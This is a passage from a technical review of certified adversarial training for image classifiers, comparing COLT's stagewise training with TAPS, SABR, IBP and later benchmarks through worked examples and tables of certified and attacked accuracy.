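COLT exploits this with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If the $r_j$ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then $\sum_j A_{kj}r_j$ also follows a Cauchy distribution, with scale $\sum_j|A_{kj}|$. The median absolute value of a Cauchy distribution centred on zero equals its scale, so to estimate this scale for each neuron, COLT passes many random lists through the front and takes the median absolute value of the results. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) had adopted random projections in certified training because the computation they need grows linearly with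 the number of hidden neurons, rather than quadratically as in earlier approaches.

In the small network, the first neuron's value before the ReLU is $x_1+x_2$, so the true sum of absolute weights is 2. Suppose three random draws are (0.3, 1.2), (−2.5, 0.4) and (0.9, −4.0). Their sums are 1.5, −2.1 and −3.1. The median absolute value of these sums is 2.1, close to the true sum of 2.

An estimate that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. If the median had been 1.5, the neuron's range would have been −1.5 to 1.5, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.375$. The first neuron could then reach at most $1+0.375+0.375=1.75$ in the computed region, although the allowed input (1, 1) gives it the value 2. The estimates are therefore acceptable for training but not for a proof.

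### A region that stays still while the tail learns

Freezing earlier layers helps when training uses the result of a search to update the weights. It does not make any single search easier, because all the weights are fixed during a search whether or not the earlier layers will change afterwards.

Suppose the region is fixed and the search has found its worst point $z^*$. If $z^*$ is the only worst point, Danskin's theorem says that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the tail's weights equals the gradient of the loss at $z^*$, with $z^*$ held fixed. Training can therefore treat $z^*$ as an ordinary training example. Changing the weights can also move the worst point, but a small move has no first-order effect on the loss because $z^*$ is a maximum.

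In the small network, the margin at the zonotope's worst point, (1.5, 1.5), is $2.5-v_1h_1-v_2h_2=-0.5$ when both tail weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are 1. Lowering either weight by 0.1 raises the margin at that point by 0.15, so lowering both to 0.8 raises it by 0.6, to 0.1. This is also the new worst margin over the whole zonotope, because the zonotope has not moved and its worst point is still (1.5, 1.5).

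On real inputs, the worst margin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the network now predicts the other class only when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 3.125, rather than 2.5.

If the earlier layers were also trained, an update driven by other images in the batch might increase their weights by a quarter. The zonotope would grow with them, the largest value of $h_1+h_2$ would rise from 3 to 3.75, and the worst margin would return to $2.5-0.8\times3.75=-0.5$.

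Joint training can account for such movement by holding $e$ fixed and computing how $a+Ae$ changes with the front's weights. But that means differentiating through every range, slope and shift in the front, and in COLT's case through medians of random numbers as well. Freezing removes this calculation. It is convenient but not necessary, since Mao and colleagues train both parts jointly by defining suitable gradients for boxes.

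Freezing the earlier layers would also let a program compute each image's zonotope once and reuse it for the rest of the stage. Xu and colleagues' algorithm recomputes it for every batch. Reuse would be difficult anyway, because COLT's code randomly flips and crops the training images, as De Palma and colleagues note, so the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice.

### Fewer layers and fewer ReLU patterns

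An attack on pixels computes the loss and its gradient through the entire network at every step. When the attack is on a hidden layer, the nonlinear part of that calculation covers only the layers that follow. By a rough count from the layer sizes that Xu and colleagues list, the layers after the last convolution account for about a fifth of the multiplications in their CIFAR-10 network.

The saving is smaller than this fraction suggests, because each step of the clipped search also multiplies by $A$ and $A^{\mathsf T}$. If the program doesn't have enough memory to store these matrices, it has to compute the products by passing numbers forwards and backwards through the front's weighted sums and slopes. Either way, the search avoids the front's kinks.

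Those kinks are the main reason exact search is hard. Each ReLU is either on or off, and while none switches, the network is affine, meaning its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Finding the worst input for one on/off pattern is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. But if $k$ neurons can switch, there may be up to $2^k$ patterns to check. De Palma and colleagues describe exact verifiers that divide the problem by fixing one switching neuron on or off at a time, and discard a branch once a bound shows it needs no further search. The problem is NP-hard in general, and they consider exact verification too computationally demanding to run during training.

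When the attack starts at a deeper layer, the search no longer has to cover which neurons in the earlier layers are on or off. Xu and colleagues' network has about 49,000 hidden neurons, but only 250 of them come after the last convolution. A search that starts there involves at most $2^{250}$ on/off patterns, which is still far too many to list but much fewer than a search over pixels can involve.

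Two ReLUs are enough for an attack on the input to get stuck. In the small network, both neurons are off whenever $x_1$ is below $-|x_2|$. The gradient is zero there, so PGD stays where it started and returns a margin of 2.5, although the true worst margin is 0.5. This region covers a quarter of the input square, so a single random start fails with probability 1/4, and three independent starts all fail with probability 1/64.

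The zonotope has no dead area. The sum to maximise is $h_1+h_2=1+x_1+0.5e_3+0.5e_4$, and its gradient with respect to $e=(x_1,x_2,e_3,e_4)$ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) everywhere. One step of size 2 from $e=0$ leads to (2, 0, 1, 1), which clipping changes to (1, 0, 1, 1). This is the zonotope's worst point, where both neurons equal 1.5. Eight steps of size 0.25, the setting Xu and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, reach the same point.

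The search now succeeds from every starting point, but it solves the looser problem, which includes the spurious points and has a worst margin of −0.5 instead of 0.5.

### When the tail is affine

Once no ReLU is left in the tail, the attacker can do without a search altogether. The margin over a given rival class then has the form $m(z)=w^{\mathsf T}z+b$, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights and $b$ the difference between their constants. On the zonotope this becomes

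$$m(a+Ae)=w^{\mathsf T}a+b+\sum_j (A^{\mathsf T}w)_j\,e_j.$$

Each $e_j$ appears in just one term, and the attacker can choose it independently of the others. The best choice is −1 where $(A^{\mathsf T}w)_j$ is positive and 1 where it is negative, so each term contributes $-|(A^{\mathsf T}w)_j|$. The worst margin is

$$\min_{z\in C}m(z)=w^{\mathsf T}a+b-\|A^{\mathsf T}w\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values.

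For the small network, $w=(-1,-1)$, $b=2.5$ and

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&-0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The margin at the centre is $2.5-1=1.5$. The entries of $A^{\mathsf T}w=(-1,0,-0.5,-0.5)$ have absolute values that add up to 2, so the worst margin is $1.5-2=-0.5$. With both tail weights at 0.8, the margin at the centre is 1.7 and the absolute values add up to 1.6, so the worst margin is 0.1. Both results agree with the search.

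With ten classes, the formula gives the exact worst margin for each of the nine rivals to the correct class. It does not give the largest cross-entropy loss. Even when the tail is affine, that loss can have local maxima below its global maximum. Suppose $e$ is a single number between −1 and 1, and there are two rivals whose scores minus the correct class's score are $3e-2$ and $-2e-3$. At $e=1$ the first rival leads by 1, so the tail makes a mistake. But from any start below about −0.28, the loss rises towards $e=-1$, where the correct class beats both rivals. About 36% of uniformly random starts are in that range. The formula avoids this problem by treating each rival separately.

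COLT stops one stage before the closed form would apply and make the search unnecessary. In De Palma and colleagues' numbering, COLT attacks layers 0 to $n-2$ of an $n$-layer network in successive stages, so even in the final stage the tail contains one ReLU layer before the output.

Wong and Kolter's method propagates the convex region through every layer to the network's output and trains on the resulting bound. It involves no search that could miss the worst case, but the relaxation errors from all the layers accumulate in the bound. COLT's stages combine a convex region for the earlier layers with a search through the later ones.

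### What stays difficult

As long as the tail contains ReLUs, its loss can still have flat areas and local maxima that are not the global maximum, and PGD can stop at any of them. A convex region does not prevent this, because the loss may still rise and fall along a straight line inside it. Every COLT stage has at least one ReLU layer in the tail, so PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in any stage.

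The region also gets looser with depth, which can bring back some of the switches that the deeper attack removed. Suppose the small network has another neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-2.5)$. No allowed input makes $h_1+h_2$ larger than 2, so this neuron is always off. But in the zonotope, $h_1+h_2$ runs from −1 to 3, so the neuron's value before the ReLU runs from −3.5 to 0.5, and the search has to treat the neuron as able to switch.

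If COLT then moves the attack past this neuron, the neuron needs its own band, with slope $0.5/4=0.125$ and shift $3.5\times0.5/8\approx0.22$. The new region allows the neuron to output up to 0.5, although its output is 0 for every permitted image. This error carries into later layers, which add more error.

How well a network resists the search is therefore only a rough guide to what a verifier can prove about it. Fan and Li warn that a lower loss on latent adversarial examples does not necessarily mean better certified robustness, and they describe COLT's penalties as a way to reduce the mismatch between the two.

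### What a frozen front cannot learn

Some networks have the same worst-case margin as the small network but are much easier to bound. Add 2 to both values before the ReLU, and raise the tail's constant from 2.5 to 6.5 to compensate:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+2),\quad \text{margin}=6.5-h_1-h_2.$$

The values before the ReLU now run from 0 to 4. The ReLUs leave them unchanged, so neither neuron needs a band and the zonotope is exactly the reachable set. On the allowed inputs $h_1+h_2=2x_1+4$, so the margin is $2.5-2x_1$. As before, it is 2.5 at the clean input and 0.5 at worst. The zonotope now gives the worst case as 0.5 instead of −0.5, so the proof succeeds.

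Only training the front could make this change. With the original front frozen, the tail had to shrink its weights to 0.8 to reach a positive bound, so it needed larger activations to predict the other class. A trainable front could have removed the spurious points without changing the tail's weights. However, a front whose ReLUs never switch is linear around this image, which limits how complicated the decision boundary can be there. The change also wouldn't have helped a method that uses boxes, because the box still has a corner where both neurons equal 4 and the margin is −1.5.

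Mao and colleagues object more generally that COLT never trains the front specifically for precise bounds, and only teaches the tail to tolerate the imprecision. This is slightly too strong, because COLT's penalty on ranges that cross zero does act on each layer in the stage before COLT freezes it. If both neurons in the small network receive a shift of $s$, their ranges run from $s-2$ to $s+2$ and each neuron's penalty is $4-s^2$, which falls from 4 to 0 as $s$ goes from 0 to 2. Training with this penalty therefore encourages the same change that makes the zonotope tight.

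But the penalty covers only one layer at a time, and COLT has to set the penalty's strength before the later layers have finished training. If a band that seemed narrow enough in the second stage proves too wide in the fourth, training can no longer narrow it, because the layers that produce it are frozen. Nor can training still correct those layers if they have failed to keep classes apart.

Although freezing earlier layers reduces the work in each search, stagewise training still takes a long time because the number of stages grows with the number of layers. Mao and colleagues report that COLT needs almost two days to train a four-layer network. They also report that loose bounds at the front of the network force it to rely on mixed-integer programming for its proofs, an exact method that requires a lot of computation.

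### The missing measurement

To test directly whether the search gets easier, one would compare, at every stage, the loss PGD reaches inside the region with the true maximum loss over that region. No published study appears to have done this for COLT.

The closest test is by Mao and colleagues, who compared several estimates of the worst-case loss on a small MNIST network with exact values from mixed-integer programming. TAPS, their joint method, had the smallest average error. But the exact values are for the worst allowed image, not the worst point in the box, so the error combines the looseness of the box with any failure of the search to find its worst point. The comparison also covers complete networks, not successive stages.

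On MNIST at 0.3, with one random start, TAPS reached 93.36% certified accuracy when the attack inside the box took a single step and 93.46% when it took 100. Either one step already comes close to the worst point, or training doesn't need a point that close. In both cases a short search was enough without any freezing. This suggests, though only indirectly, that where the attack is applied matters more here than freezing the earlier layers.

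After each training stage, Xu and colleagues attacked the third ReLU layer of a COLT network with 150 small steps. The share of test images that survived the attack rose from 47.5% to 62.1% over the stages. The network may have become more robust at that layer, or the attack may have become worse at finding mistakes, and we can't tell how much each contributed without knowing the true maximum. Mixed-integer programming could compute that maximum for each stage's region in a network as small as the one Mao and colleagues analysed.

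## Experiments scored by proof: certified accuracy of stagewise and joint training

Certified accuracy measures robustness to input perturbations, even when the training attack targeted a hidden layer. A weak attack during training cannot inflate it, but it depends on the verifier as well as the network, and the experiments below used several verifiers.

### COLT's scores and cost

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* reported that a COLT network classified 78.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60.5% at 2/255. The best competing method scored 71.5% and 54.0%. COLT improved both figures, although certified training usually gives up some accuracy on unaltered images to make proofs possible.

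At 8/255 the two figures were 51.7% and 27.5%, according to a comparison by Mao and colleagues. COLT's certified accuracy on MNIST also fell with radius, from 97.1% at 0.1 to 85.7% at 0.3. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a box through every layer to the output and trains the whole network on the resulting bound, later reached 93.1% at 0.3. A plausible reason for COLT's weakness at large radii is that larger perturbations push more neurons' ranges across zero, which loosens the zonotopes.

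The CIFAR-10 network was small. Xu and colleagues, who reran COLT, describe it as having three convolutional layers with 32, 32 and 128 filters, a layer of 250 neurons and an output layer. Training and certifying it could still take days.

Much of the proof time went on images that the quick methods couldn't settle. Xu and colleagues, following COLT's procedure, first try linear relaxations, which replace each ReLU with straight-line bounds. If these fail, they encode the last layer exactly, as a mixed-integer programme. Finally, they add up to 50 binary variables for the ReLUs after the last convolution, each recording whether one neuron is on or off, and keep a relaxation for the rest.

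The small network from the theory sections shows how much binary variables can matter. Its two neurons have values from −2 to 2 before the ReLU, and its margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. The relaxation allows each output to lie anywhere between the ReLU's graph and the line $z/2+1$ above it. The total $h_1+h_2$ can then reach 3, so the worst margin is −0.5 and the proof fails. One binary variable does not help, because with the first neuron on, the input (1, 1) gives $h_1=2$ and the relaxation still allows $h_2=1$, so the total can still be 3. With a binary variable for each neuron, the verifier checks all four on/off cases exactly and finds a highest total of 2, so the worst margin is 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

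### What the later stages added

Xu and colleagues trained COLT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, saved the network after each stage and certified all four versions. They also attacked each version at the third ReLU layer, and did the same for their own variant of COLT.

| After stage | COLT, certified | COLT, attacked at the third ReLU layer | Xu and colleagues' variant, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 47.5% | 54.1% |
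| 2 | 48.2% | 54.5% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 62.1% | 62.8% |

COLT's certified accuracy rose by 19.6 points after the first stage, mostly during the second and third stages. This is the most direct evidence that stagewise training makes a network robust to input perturbations.

Each stage added 200 passes through the training data. Within a stage, the learning rate starts at 0.03 and, after 60 passes, halves every ten passes, ending near two millionths. It presumably restarts at each stage, because otherwise the later stages could hardly have changed the weights. The later networks therefore had more training and more restarts as well as deeper attacks and frozen layers. Two controls could separate these effects, but Xu and colleagues report neither. One would train for 800 passes with the same restarts but keep the attack at the pixels. The other would move the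 attack deeper without freezing any layers.

The last stage gives a cleaner comparison for the hidden-layer score, because COLT has frozen all three convolutional layers by then. The region at the third ReLU layer therefore stays essentially the same while the later layers train. The score at that layer rose from 60.8% to 62.1%, and certified accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Extra training of the later layers could explain both gains, but changes in the frozen layers could not.

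Xu and colleagues' variant keeps the stages but adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows as the network's output probabilities for the clean image and the attacked point move apart, and it has more weight when the network gives the correct class a low probability. After the first stage, the variant had a certified accuracy of 54.1%, against COLT's 40.0%, with the same number of passes and no frozen layers in either. The change of loss thus added 14 points, almost three quarters of what COLT gained from its three later stages. By the fourth stage the variant's lead had shrunk to 3.2 points, so the gains from the penalty and from the later stages seem to partly overlap.

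Fan and Li found something similar with a method that also lowers a bound computed from boxes. Freezing one layer after another and training the rest on latent adversarial examples improved certified robustness, but their method was already competitive when the attack was applied at the input. They also found that strong latent adversarial examples were easy to find when the outer region was loose.

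Published figures for COLT's final certified accuracy at the same radius range from 58.1% to 60.5%. Xu and colleagues give 59.6% in their stage-by-stage results but 58.6% in their main comparison, where natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) is 80.0%. The lab's web page for *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* has a different abstract, presumably an older one, which gives 58.1% certified and 78.8% natural accuracy.

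### Training the front and tail together

Mao and colleagues' TAPS runs PGD inside a box at the front's output. Like COLT, it combines an outer region with a hidden-layer search, but it does not freeze the front. Updating the front requires a rule for how the point $\hat z$ that PGD finds would move if the box changed. PGD does not give a well-defined rule for this movement, so TAPS adds one, called a gradient connector.

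For neuron $i$, let the box run from $l_i$ to $u_i$. The connector sets

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_i}{\partial u_i}=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{u_i-\hat z_i}{c\,(u_i-l_i)}\right),$$

and uses the mirror image of this rule for $l_i$. If $\hat z_i$ lies on the upper wall, it moves fully with that wall. The effect falls as the point moves away from the wall, and reaches zero at a fraction $c$ of the box's width. Mao and colleagues use $c=0.5$.

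In the small network, each neuron's box runs from 0 to 2 and the worst point is the corner (2, 2). Both coordinates are at their upper limits, so the connector passes the full gradient to the front. The first neuron's upper limit is the sum of the absolute values of its two incoming weights, so reducing one of these weights by 0.1 lowers the limit by 0.1 and raises the margin at the corner by the same amount. COLT cannot use this gradient because it has already frozen those weights.

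If PGD had stopped at 1.5, the connector would have passed half the gradient to the upper bound and none to the lower bound. A stricter rule, which passes gradient to a bound only when the point lies exactly on it, would have passed none to either. Mao and colleagues found that this stricter rule gave lower accuracy on both unaltered images and latent adversarial examples.

Unlike COLT, TAPS multiplies the loss from the hidden-layer search by the interval loss for the whole network, so training encourages tight boxes as well as resistance to the search.

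SABR and STAPS are also useful for comparison. SABR first attacks the pixels, then places a small box around the image it finds and carries that box through the network to the output. The small box covers only part of the allowed set but is much tighter than the full box. STAPS carries SABR's small box through the front layers and then attacks inside the resulting box.

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, taking the older methods' scores from the papers that reported them. The comparison included IBP-R, De Palma and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network on adversarial images and adds an interval-based penalty.

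| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| TAPS | 75.09% | 61.56% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |

### Does joint training explain the lead over COLT?

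Mao and colleagues attribute TAPS's higher certified accuracy to training both parts together. At 2/255, TAPS leads COLT by only 1.06 points, and its natural accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Each certified score has a standard error of about half a point from the random choice of 10,000 test images alone. The lead is also smaller than the spread among COLT's published scores.

The two networks differed in many other ways. Mao and colleagues' network had seven convolutional and linear layers and batch normalisation, while COLT's had five layers. TAPS uses boxes where COLT uses zonotopes, and it also trains on the interval loss. Mao and colleagues also used a newer branching verifier, MN-BaB, whose bounds cover several neurons together.

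The choice of verifier can change certified accuracy by far more than one point. For the TAPS network at 2/255, MN-BaB certified 61.56% of images, while interval bounds alone certified 24.36%. Mao and colleagues compare TAPS against COLT's published score rather than rerunning MN-BaB on COLT's original network, which would show how much of the difference between the two methods comes from the verifier.

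At 8/255, TAPS leads COLT by 7.6 points, a gap too large to attribute to noise. But plain interval training, with no hidden-layer search, already leads COLT by 7.5 points. Interval training also updates all layers together, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the lead comes from joint training and how much from the interval loss.

IBP-R also trains all layers jointly, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 is only 27.87%, about the same as COLT's, so joint training alone is not enough to reach the roughly 35% that other methods achieve. Those methods all train on a loss computed from boxes carried through to the output, which is a more likely source of the gain at the larger radius.

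A network can match TAPS at 2/255 without joint training. Xu and colleagues' variant trains in stages and freezes layers as COLT does, yet it scored 62.8% certified and 77.7% natural accuracy, both higher than TAPS. At 8/255 it reached only 29.8% certified accuracy, well below TAPS. A better loss alone closed the gap at the smaller radius, which suggests that freezing was not the main limit on COLT.

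A fair test would train the TAPS network twice with the same loss and verifier, once as designed and once in stages with the earlier layers frozen. Mao and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their experiment with the stricter connector comes closest, but the earlier layers in it still train whenever the attack reaches the boundary of the box.

Joint training did not save much time at the small radius either. Training TAPS at 2/255 took about 39 hours on one graphics card. Mao and colleagues report almost two days for COLT, though the TAPS network was larger and the hardware may have differed. At 8/255, with a much shorter tail, TAPS took about seven and a half hours.

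### Where to attack the network

Mao and colleagues also trained the same architecture with the cut at different depths. This experiment avoids most of the problems of comparing TAPS with COLT, since the method, network and verifier stay the same. TAPS becomes interval training when the tail has no ReLU layers. If all six are in the tail, the search begins before the box has passed through a ReLU.

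| ReLU layers in the tail | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Certified with intervals only, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.32% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 34.60% |
| 1 | 57.78% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 35.10% |
| 2 | 57.83% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 33.12% |
| 3 | 58.89% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 33.12% |
| 4 | 60.38% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 34.35% |
| 5 | 63.00% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 33.72% |
| 6 | 62.73% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 34.44% |

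At 2/255, the best result came from attacking very early in the network, with five ReLU layers in the tail. Moving the attack deeper, until only one ReLU layer remained there, lowered certified accuracy by about four points. COLT's last stage also leaves one ReLU layer in the tail, but its certified accuracy had risen as the attack moved deeper. The two results are compatible because boxes lose precision quickly with depth, while COLT's zonotopes lose it more slowly. COLT had also trained its network against the earlier attacks before reaching the deepest one.

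Starting the search at a hidden layer contributed little at this radius. Starting it before any ReLU gave 61.11%, only 0.45 points below the best result. Most of TAPS's gain over interval training seems to come from replacing interval bounds in the later layers with a search, and almost none from passing the box through the first ReLU layer beforehand.

At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with one ReLU layer in the tail, but all seven results lie within two points of each other. Mao and colleagues suspect that the larger tails were harder to train. The network trained with one ReLU layer in the tail resisted hidden-layer attacks best at every cut they tested, although a network trained at a particular cut should normally do best there. The other networks were therefore probably not trained as well as they could have been.

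### Robust networks that resist proof

In an ablation on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues kept one ReLU layer in the tail and varied how strongly the search and interval losses influenced the updates, including settings where the interval loss counted for less.

| Training loss | Natural | Attacked | Certified | Average proof time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss only | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
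| Both, default weighting | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| Both, search weighted 4 times the default | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| Hidden-layer search only | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

With hidden-layer search alone, the network classified 94.5% of the images correctly under attacks at the input, but the verifier could certify only 17.5%. For the last two rows, Mao and colleagues evaluated only as much of the test set as they could finish in two days, which at 817 seconds per image is roughly 210 images. The attacked score therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its apparent lead over the other rows is weak evidence of a real difference. The drop in certified accuracy is far too large for sampling error to explain.

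The front and tail trained together in every row, so joint training did not make the network provable without the interval loss, even though the search covered only the last ReLU layer.

Resistance to the hidden-layer search probably accounts for only part of COLT's certified accuracy. COLT's penalty on ranges that cross zero also leaves a verifier fewer cases to consider. Xu and colleagues could already certify 40.0% of images after the first stage, when the attack still perturbs the pixels.

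### Later benchmarks

*CTBENCH* retrained eight methods on the same seven-layer network and tuned each one systematically. Two of them, PGD and EDAC, are adversarial training methods that make no use of bounds. The others are IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS, CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds at the output, and MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of an adversarial loss and the interval loss:

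$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The benchmark leaves out COLT and all other stagewise methods, on the grounds that interval-based methods now do better. It also corrects errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of a batch. Some implementations used different statistics for the attack and the ordinary loss, so the two were computed on slightly different networks.

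| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0 | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0 | 35.93% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | about 0 | 72.42% | 78.95% | about 0 | 42.48% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
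| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

The "about 0" entries are based on ten images per network. The verifier could not certify any of them within 1,000 seconds, so the true shares could be well above zero.

The hidden-layer search no longer improves certified accuracy at 8/255, where TAPS scores 35.25% and plain IBP scores 35.28%. At 2/255 TAPS leads IBP by 5.3 points, but MTL-IBP beats both without searching a hidden layer. STAPS, which adds a hidden-layer search to SABR, gains 0.6 points of certified accuracy over SABR but loses 0.8 points of natural accuracy.

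*CTBENCH* offers an explanation for this pattern. At small radii, the methods with the highest certified accuracy were those that put the least pressure on the network to have tight boxes. SABR reduces this pressure by using a smaller box and MTL-IBP by giving the interval loss less weight, while the hidden-layer search in TAPS reduces it in the later layers.

The benchmark also found that joint certified training can make the worst-case search easier without freezing anything. It sampled 50 points around each MNIST image and counted the neurons that switched on or off between them. At radius 0.1, interval training left about a third as many switching neurons as EDAC. With fewer switches, a gradient attack is less likely to get stuck.

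Small differences between methods also depend on few images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods succeeded on 9,180 of the 10,000 test images and all six failed on 452, so their scores could differ only on the remaining 368.

Better tuning raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 52.85% to 55.99%, a gain about three times TAPS's lead over COLT in the original comparison. Nobody has similarly retuned COLT on a modern network with a modern verifier, so its 2020 scores may understate the certified accuracy that stagewise training can reach.

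Kaulen and colleagues argue that even a well-tuned pair of scores is a poor basis for ranking methods, because each method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of settings for which no other setting improves one score without lowering the other. By this standard, neither COLT nor TAPS is better at 2/255 in the original comparison, because COLT has higher natural accuracy and TAPS has higher certified accuracy. SABR and STAPS beat COLT on both.

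For each method and radius, Kaulen and colleagues ran three automated searches of 100 settings each. They tested IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and two close relatives of MTL-IBP, but not COLT, TAPS or STAPS. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR generally had the best natural accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four main methods contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. The 2026 results suggest that progress at the larger radius has stalled, but they cannot show whether stagewise or hidden-layer methods would do better.

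Kaulen and colleagues also found a bias that affects much of the field: researchers commonly choose their settings using test-set results. Their own main comparison did the same to match earlier work. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every front on CIFAR-10 got worse. A one-point difference between two papers could therefore reflect how much each team tuned on the test images.

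### Certified training and accuracy under attack

Certified training can make a network less robust to attacks than adversarial training does, even though more of its robustness can be proved. In *CTBENCH* at 2/255, PGD training kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, against 67.69% for the best certified method, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about ten points higher. At 8/255, the best certified method slightly beat PGD training, 36.11% to 35.93%, but EDAC, another adversarial training method, reached 42.48%.

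The gap nearly disappears on easier data. On MNIST, at a perturbation radius of 0.3, TAPS was 94.66% accurate under attack, compared with 93.83% for PGD training and 95.02% for EDAC. *CTBENCH* used different attacks for the two groups of networks, though it describes the attacks as similar in strength.

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) mainly concluded that networks trained with the certified methods it tested were less robust to attack than those trained with multi-step adversarial training. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), De Palma, Durand and colleagues point out that the earlier paper's appendix contains some results showing the opposite, though the training schedules differed between methods. They suspected that certified training had looked worse partly because researchers had tuned it for provable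 robustness, and they tested it with resistance to attack as the aim.

Their experiments combined interval-based losses with single-step gradient attacks. These attacks take little computation, but training with them can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack while its accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses to almost zero. With the simplest one-step attack on CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255 and by the third pass through the data at 24/255. Adding a suitable amount of interval-based loss prevented the collapse at both radii.

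When De Palma and colleagues tuned the interval loss to make proofs as easy as possible at 8/255, accuracy under attack fell below that of one-step training alone, but a weaker setting could improve it. At 24/255, some of their networks, trained using a stronger one-step attack with added noise, resisted a strong set of attacks better than networks trained with five-step PGD, and took less time to train. They also report that pure interval training beat ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10, and that shallower networks and longer training favoured the interval-based methods. In all of these experiments, the layers were trained jointly and the training attacks perturbed the pixels.

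## Experiments scored by attack: image classifiers trained on perturbed activations

Three research groups have trained image classifiers on perturbed activations without computing an outer region, then attacked the trained networks at the input. All three update every layer throughout training, so their experiments don't test freezing. They report accuracy under attack, which a stronger attack could lower.

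### Perturbing activations with the previous batch's gradients

The method in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* adds almost no computation because it reuses gradients that ordinary training already calculated for the previous batch. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take the sign of each stored gradient, multiply it by a small step size and add the result to the current batch's activations at the same layer, leaving the pixels unchanged.

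The step size at each layer is proportional to the range of that layer's gradients. This does nothing to prevent the inflation of activations described earlier, and may encourage it. If the network multiplies its activations by 10, their gradients and the step both become ten times smaller.

The stored gradients come from other images, mostly of other classes, but they still work as an attack when applied at all layers together. The strongest version cut the test accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network from 92.4% to 14.19%. Accuracy hardly fell when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied the stored gradients to the pixels alone.

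The method worked well as a regulariser, raising accuracy on unaltered images from 91.53% to 94.1% for a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 56.1% to 59.2% for an older network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. To test robustness, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network by perturbing the pixels of its input images with a single gradient step, at five strengths.

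| Training | Unaltered images | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| One-step attacks on the pixels | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Hidden layers, current gradients | 90.9% | 87.79% | 69.92% |
| Hidden layers, previous batch's gradients | 91.2% | 87.95% | 68.37% |

Perturbing only hidden layers made the network much more resistant to this attack at the input. It did slightly better than training on attacked pixels when the attack was weak, but almost nine points worse when the attack was strong. Old gradients explain only part of that gap, because the version with current gradients still trailed by seven points.

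A side experiment on a small two-layer network suggests another explanation. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured how strongly the hidden activations responded to input changes in different directions. Training on attacked pixels weakened the response in every direction, while the layerwise method mainly weakened it in directions where it was already small. The front's Lipschitz constant depends on the strongest response, so the layerwise method probably did little to reduce it.

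A network can learn to defeat one-step attacks without becoming robust to others, which seriously limits what can be concluded from the table. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not report PGD scores for these networks, so either kind of training could look better here than it is.

### Fragile hidden layers in robust networks

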